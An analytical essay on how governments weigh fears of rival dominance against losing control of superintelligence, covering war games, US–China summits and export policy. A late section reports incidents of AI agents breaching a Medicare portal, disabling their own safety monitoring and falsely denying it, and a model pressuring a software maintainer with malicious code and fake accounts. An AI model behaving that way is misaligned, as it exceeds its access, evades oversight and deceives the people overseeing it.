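Most countries have no prospect of building a superintelligence first, but an uncontrolled one could kill their people too. If such a country scores life under any winner at 50 and a halt at 60, a race is worth 50(1 − *p*) to it, so it should prefer a halt even if the machines are safe. No rival could plausibly accuse it of wanting to stop others so that it could win.

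In a post on the forum LessWrong, Eva b presents a draft agreement for middle powers and argues that most of them have an interest in joining together to prevent anyone, including a superpower, from developing superintelligence. Trade restrictions are one of the agreement's main tools, and some of these countries have considerable leverage. As MIRI notes, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The Netherlands could slow a superpower's project by withholding machines and spare parts, although chips already in data centres would keep working. Taiwan would find it much harder to withhold chips, since it depends on American protection and China claims its territory.

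MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by Abecassis, compares an alliance against superintelligence to wartime coalitions between rivals. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union. But most of those partners could see an enemy army, whereas a coalition against superintelligence would have to act on a forecast that some members might doubt. Abecassis thinks some governments or companies may want the prize too much for threats to deter them, so the coalition would have to defeat their projects. In a footnote, Abecassis adds that fear that such actors might exist could be enough, but that fear would be a weak basis for a military strike.

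Abecassis imagines that either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other is unsure enough to pause. The two might then form an alliance. But if the second country kept racing, the first would face an opponent with thousands of nuclear weapons (the United States) or hundreds (China). Yudkowsky's North Korean example avoids this case because it puts the two superpowers on the same side.

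Destroying one project may also achieve little if another country takes its place. Suppose a strike stops the leader, but a third country then builds a superintelligence with probability *r*, and everyone expects an 80 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the attacker's payoff is 20 when nobody builds or control holds, and zero when control is lost, the strike is worth 20(1 − 0.8*r*). For a state that scores foreign rule at 50, waiting offers a 20 per cent chance of that outcome and is worth 10, so the strike is worthwhile only if *r* is below 62.5 per cent. A coalition therefore needs third countries to cooperate, including any friendly country that offers land and electricity to a company fleeing the ban.

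Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members would in any case deny countries outside the treaty access to AI chips and related infrastructure. Those countries could join to regain access for permitted uses, but they would then depend on the United States and China to keep restraining each other. Either superpower could leave with twelve months' notice. The treaty would allow the remaining members to try to remove the departing superpower's ability to build a superintelligence, but few of them could force a nuclear superpower to give up its chips.

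## Which fear governments and war-game players have acted on

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival close to building superintelligence. But people have played out that decision in war games, and the US and Chinese governments have spent two years dealing with each other over weaker AI. The games and those dealings offer some evidence of which fear would guide a real government.

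### What players did

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players acted as senior American officials preparing advice for the president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

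The players split much as the minister and the adviser would. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. Players' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect a decisive and lasting benefit from being first.

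Every player was advising the American president, so the exercise could not test whether China would have accepted an understanding. It also began with intelligence that China had decided to race, which real officials would probably dispute. Players may have had these fears before the game, so the result suggests how existing beliefs affect advice, not which belief a president would hold.

Another RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, made the two fears hard to tell apart. In each of its four runs, players had to advise the president on a massive cyberattack while the American government was still struggling to work out who was responsible. The minister would suspect a foreign government, while the adviser might suspect an escaped AI. If the minister prevailed but was wrong, the United States might retaliate against a country that had not attacked it.

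David Abecassis writes in MIRI's essay on deterrence that players acting for the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects in two table-top exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The result was fairly stable, because both projects continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but he calls this a limited sample.

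He gives some reasons to expect the same outside a game. Engineers can restart from the last good version of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

Abecassis does not record which fear led players to sabotage each other. But the players kept building AI at home, which fits fear of rival dominance better than fear of losing control.

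Fear of losing control may also come too late to affect how people play. In one game of this kind, the American laboratories missed the AI's misalignment because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. During a power struggle inside one laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's instructions. Players who feared a foreign dictator could therefore have faced a more urgent struggle within their own country.

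A better-known game, Intelligence Rising, typically has four teams, which represent companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek as well as governments such as China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, said attempts to shorten it further had not worked. The designers find in-person games more instructive than the online version.

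Facilitators who reviewed 43 of these games over four years found that players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was often crucial because a team could steal AI it had failed to build. These results suggest that players can see the value of restraint without trusting one another enough to maintain it, as in a trust dilemma. The results do not distinguish players who feared losing control of AI from those who feared a rival team's dominance.

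None of these games can show how likely any outcome is. War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, published a review of war games presented as analytic. Most of those games did not adequately quantify statistical significance, account for bias or include enough control games for comparison. Players' backgrounds, the judges and the rules all affect what players do. A designer who expects AI to be hard to control may write that expectation into the game.

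The small number of runs is a problem even if the game is realistic. If one game in five ended in war, six runs would have a 26 per cent chance of producing no war, and four runs a 41 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one war would require 14 runs.

### What Washington has said and done

American leaders have mostly talked about AI in the same terms as the minister. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman noted the following month that the recommendation had not yet significantly influenced policy, and that most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China. By July 2025 President Donald Trump was declaring that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

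Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gave the reasoning behind such statements, which was that American economic and military dominance would disappear if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. Some people thought Western liberal democracy might disappear with it. This reasoning closely matches the fear of rival dominance, although it is partly a fear of America losing its own dominance.

Congress has also heard the fear of losing control. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the race to superintelligence was "humanity against time and our own creation", unlike an ordinary race between two nations. But Beall also said that superintelligence built by any nation, "particularly a hostile nation", could bring an existential crisis. An official who accepted both points could use them to support either a halt or a faster American programme.

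Trump's position had changed little by September 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a New York Times report that he thought reining in AI required only a smart president. Someone who believes that can acknowledge the danger of losing control without seeing any reason to stop.

American conduct has been less consistent than these statements. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would approve exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, formerly Joe Biden's national security adviser, said, "This decision is nuts." A government that expected the winner of an AI race to rule the loser would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

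Brookings, an American think tank, published a defence of the sales. It argued that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being imminent, that progress had plateaued, and that strict controls might only shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The claim of a plateau has since proved wrong, but officials who believed it at the time would have felt little of either fear and could have approved the sales for commercial reasons.

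The US government later moved in the other direction. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that it tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026. Tighter export limits are the minister's policy, but the adviser would also want limits at home. The nearest thing to those is a voluntary accord on concerns about AI, which the leaders of six large technology companies had signed by early October.

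### Whether China is racing

Beijing has also talked about AI as a matter of national power. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes China's latest five-year plan, which calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science ...". But a country can want to lead in technology without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

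Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by American-linked actors. Some of these actors may believe it, but many belong to a technology industry that gains from the policies it supports. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published a similar doubt, that the Chinese "might be racing on an entirely different course".

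This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a secret project would leave few public traces. Chinese companies' public statements are also changing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that leaders of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea very plain. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

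If that impression is right, the minister has some reason for relief, since no Chinese leader has set out to rule the world with a superintelligence. The adviser has much less reason, because a company that thought of self-training as ordinary engineering could begin an intelligence recursion without the government ever deciding to race. The company might also take fewer precautions because it did not expect a superintelligence to result.

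### A third fear in Beijing

Chinese officials and state media have also discussed the fear of losing control. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In September Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report, translated by Cowhig (2026), on three Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

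China's official response to such warnings was mixed. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that China rebuffed what it saw as American "fearmongering". Yet *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. A government might do both if it took the danger seriously but suspected Americans of exaggerating it to slow China down.

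Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Communist Party's grip on power and to political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Puel likewise argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

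Fear of losing power at home resembles the other two fears but differs from both. Chen might worry about Chinese dissidents using an obedient AI, a possibility neither the minister nor the adviser has considered. This fear gives Beijing a reason to supervise its own companies closely, which could help with a treaty on superintelligence, but also a reason to build better AI for surveillance and censorship. It makes official Chinese statements harder to interpret, because a demand to keep AI "under human control" could also mean keeping it under the Party's control.

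On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article on the danger of losing control of AI. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

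Others may read the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It does not call for a slowdown, and some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Even so, the article makes it easier for Chinese officials to bring up the danger without seeming to repeat American propaganda. The article would be better evidence of policy if the government followed it with limits on Zhipu's plan for a self-training model.

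### Two summits in the autumn of 2026

The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting. Shortly before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

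On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he expected no AI guardrails. He wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) pointed out that this contradicted the talks on AI the two governments had just held.

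The two governments then published different accounts of the meeting, both of which Lonergan quotes. The American government promised more definite action. It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The Chinese account, whose wording is closer to the adviser's fear, said the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

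Lonergan warns that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them or provide any means of enforcement. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation, as similar steps did in the Cold War. Within about a week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down appeals for closer cooperation with China.

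Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Trump said the two leaders "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted people always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the wording as SI, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent also stressed that this had nothing to do with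 competition. Because of how the administration uses "SI", an agreement about it is not necessarily an agreement about superintelligence as the adviser would define it.

Such a promise could prevent a war that a machine started by mistake, but it would otherwise do little about the fear of losing control or the fear of a rival's dominance. A country could keep the promise and still lose control of a superintelligence in a commercial laboratory, outside any military operation. It could also keep the promise while using an obedient superintelligence to conquer its rival, with a general approving each plan.

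Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, even as Washington strengthens its restrictions on Chinese companies. The agreement extends a principle from 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's remark may show only that he saw some advantage in announcing guardrails in November, after dismissing them in September.

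### Events that feed each fear

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI gave foreign governments a new reason to fear American dominance. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They say the public faces no immediate threat.

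To Beijing, this could look like the start of what the minister feared. American companies had found something that might help a spy agency read protected messages, and Washington knew about it before the public did. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States had also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. These steps make sense if the aim is to fix the weakness, but a rival cannot easily tell whether anyone has used it first.

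The discovery falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, because the newer American standards are unaffected and anyone can adopt them. But it shows how a lead in AI could become a lead in intelligence-gathering within weeks, without a factory or missile that a satellite could see. It may also worry the adviser, because a model that can find such weaknesses might get past the protections around its own laboratory.

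Agents that acted outside their instructions gave governments more reason to fear losing control. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

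ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October, in which other agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

In a July test by the British AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. To study the accident, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked no less often, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they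 were being tested.

These were small accidents with systems that people could still switch off, so they are weak evidence about far more capable systems. Such accidents could also increase the fear of dominance. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese government portal and Beijing had heard nothing for three months, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected an American attack. The incident channel agreed in September would be most useful in such a case, provided the company told its own government promptly and Beijing believed the explanation.

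### Inferring motives from conduct

Most of these actions have more than one plausible explanation, as the table shows.

| Step | Fear that it fits best | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| American approval of H200 sales, December 2025 | Neither | Commercial gain, or disbelief in superintelligence |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Losing control | Avoiding war through misunderstanding |
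| Tighter American chip limits, November 2026 | Rival dominance | Bargaining before a summit |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Losing control, but only of weapons | Neither military wanted to hand over such decisions |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Losing control | An editorial view, or protection of Party rule |

A government's action is evidence of its motive only if a government with a different motive would have been less likely to take it. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to fear mainly a rival's dominance or mainly losing control of AI. If a government that mainly fears dominance would limit chip exports in 80 per cent of cases, and one that mainly fears losing control would do so in 60 per cent, seeing such limits raises the probability that the government mainly fears dominance only from 50 to 57 per cent.

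Closing a leading laboratory at home would be a sacrifice, and much better evidence of a government's main fear than a joint statement, because a government that mainly feared losing control would be far more likely to do it than one that mainly feared dominance. If, to use invented figures, the first would do it in 40 per cent of cases and the second in only 2 per cent, seeing a closure would raise the probability that the government mainly feared losing control to about 95 per cent.

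Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have closed one of its own leading AI laboratories. Both may mainly fear a rival's dominance, but a government terrified of losing control might also keep building if it expected its rival to do so. A government that did not believe in superintelligence would also keep building, and it might sign an agreement about superintelligence more readily because it would think it was giving up nothing.
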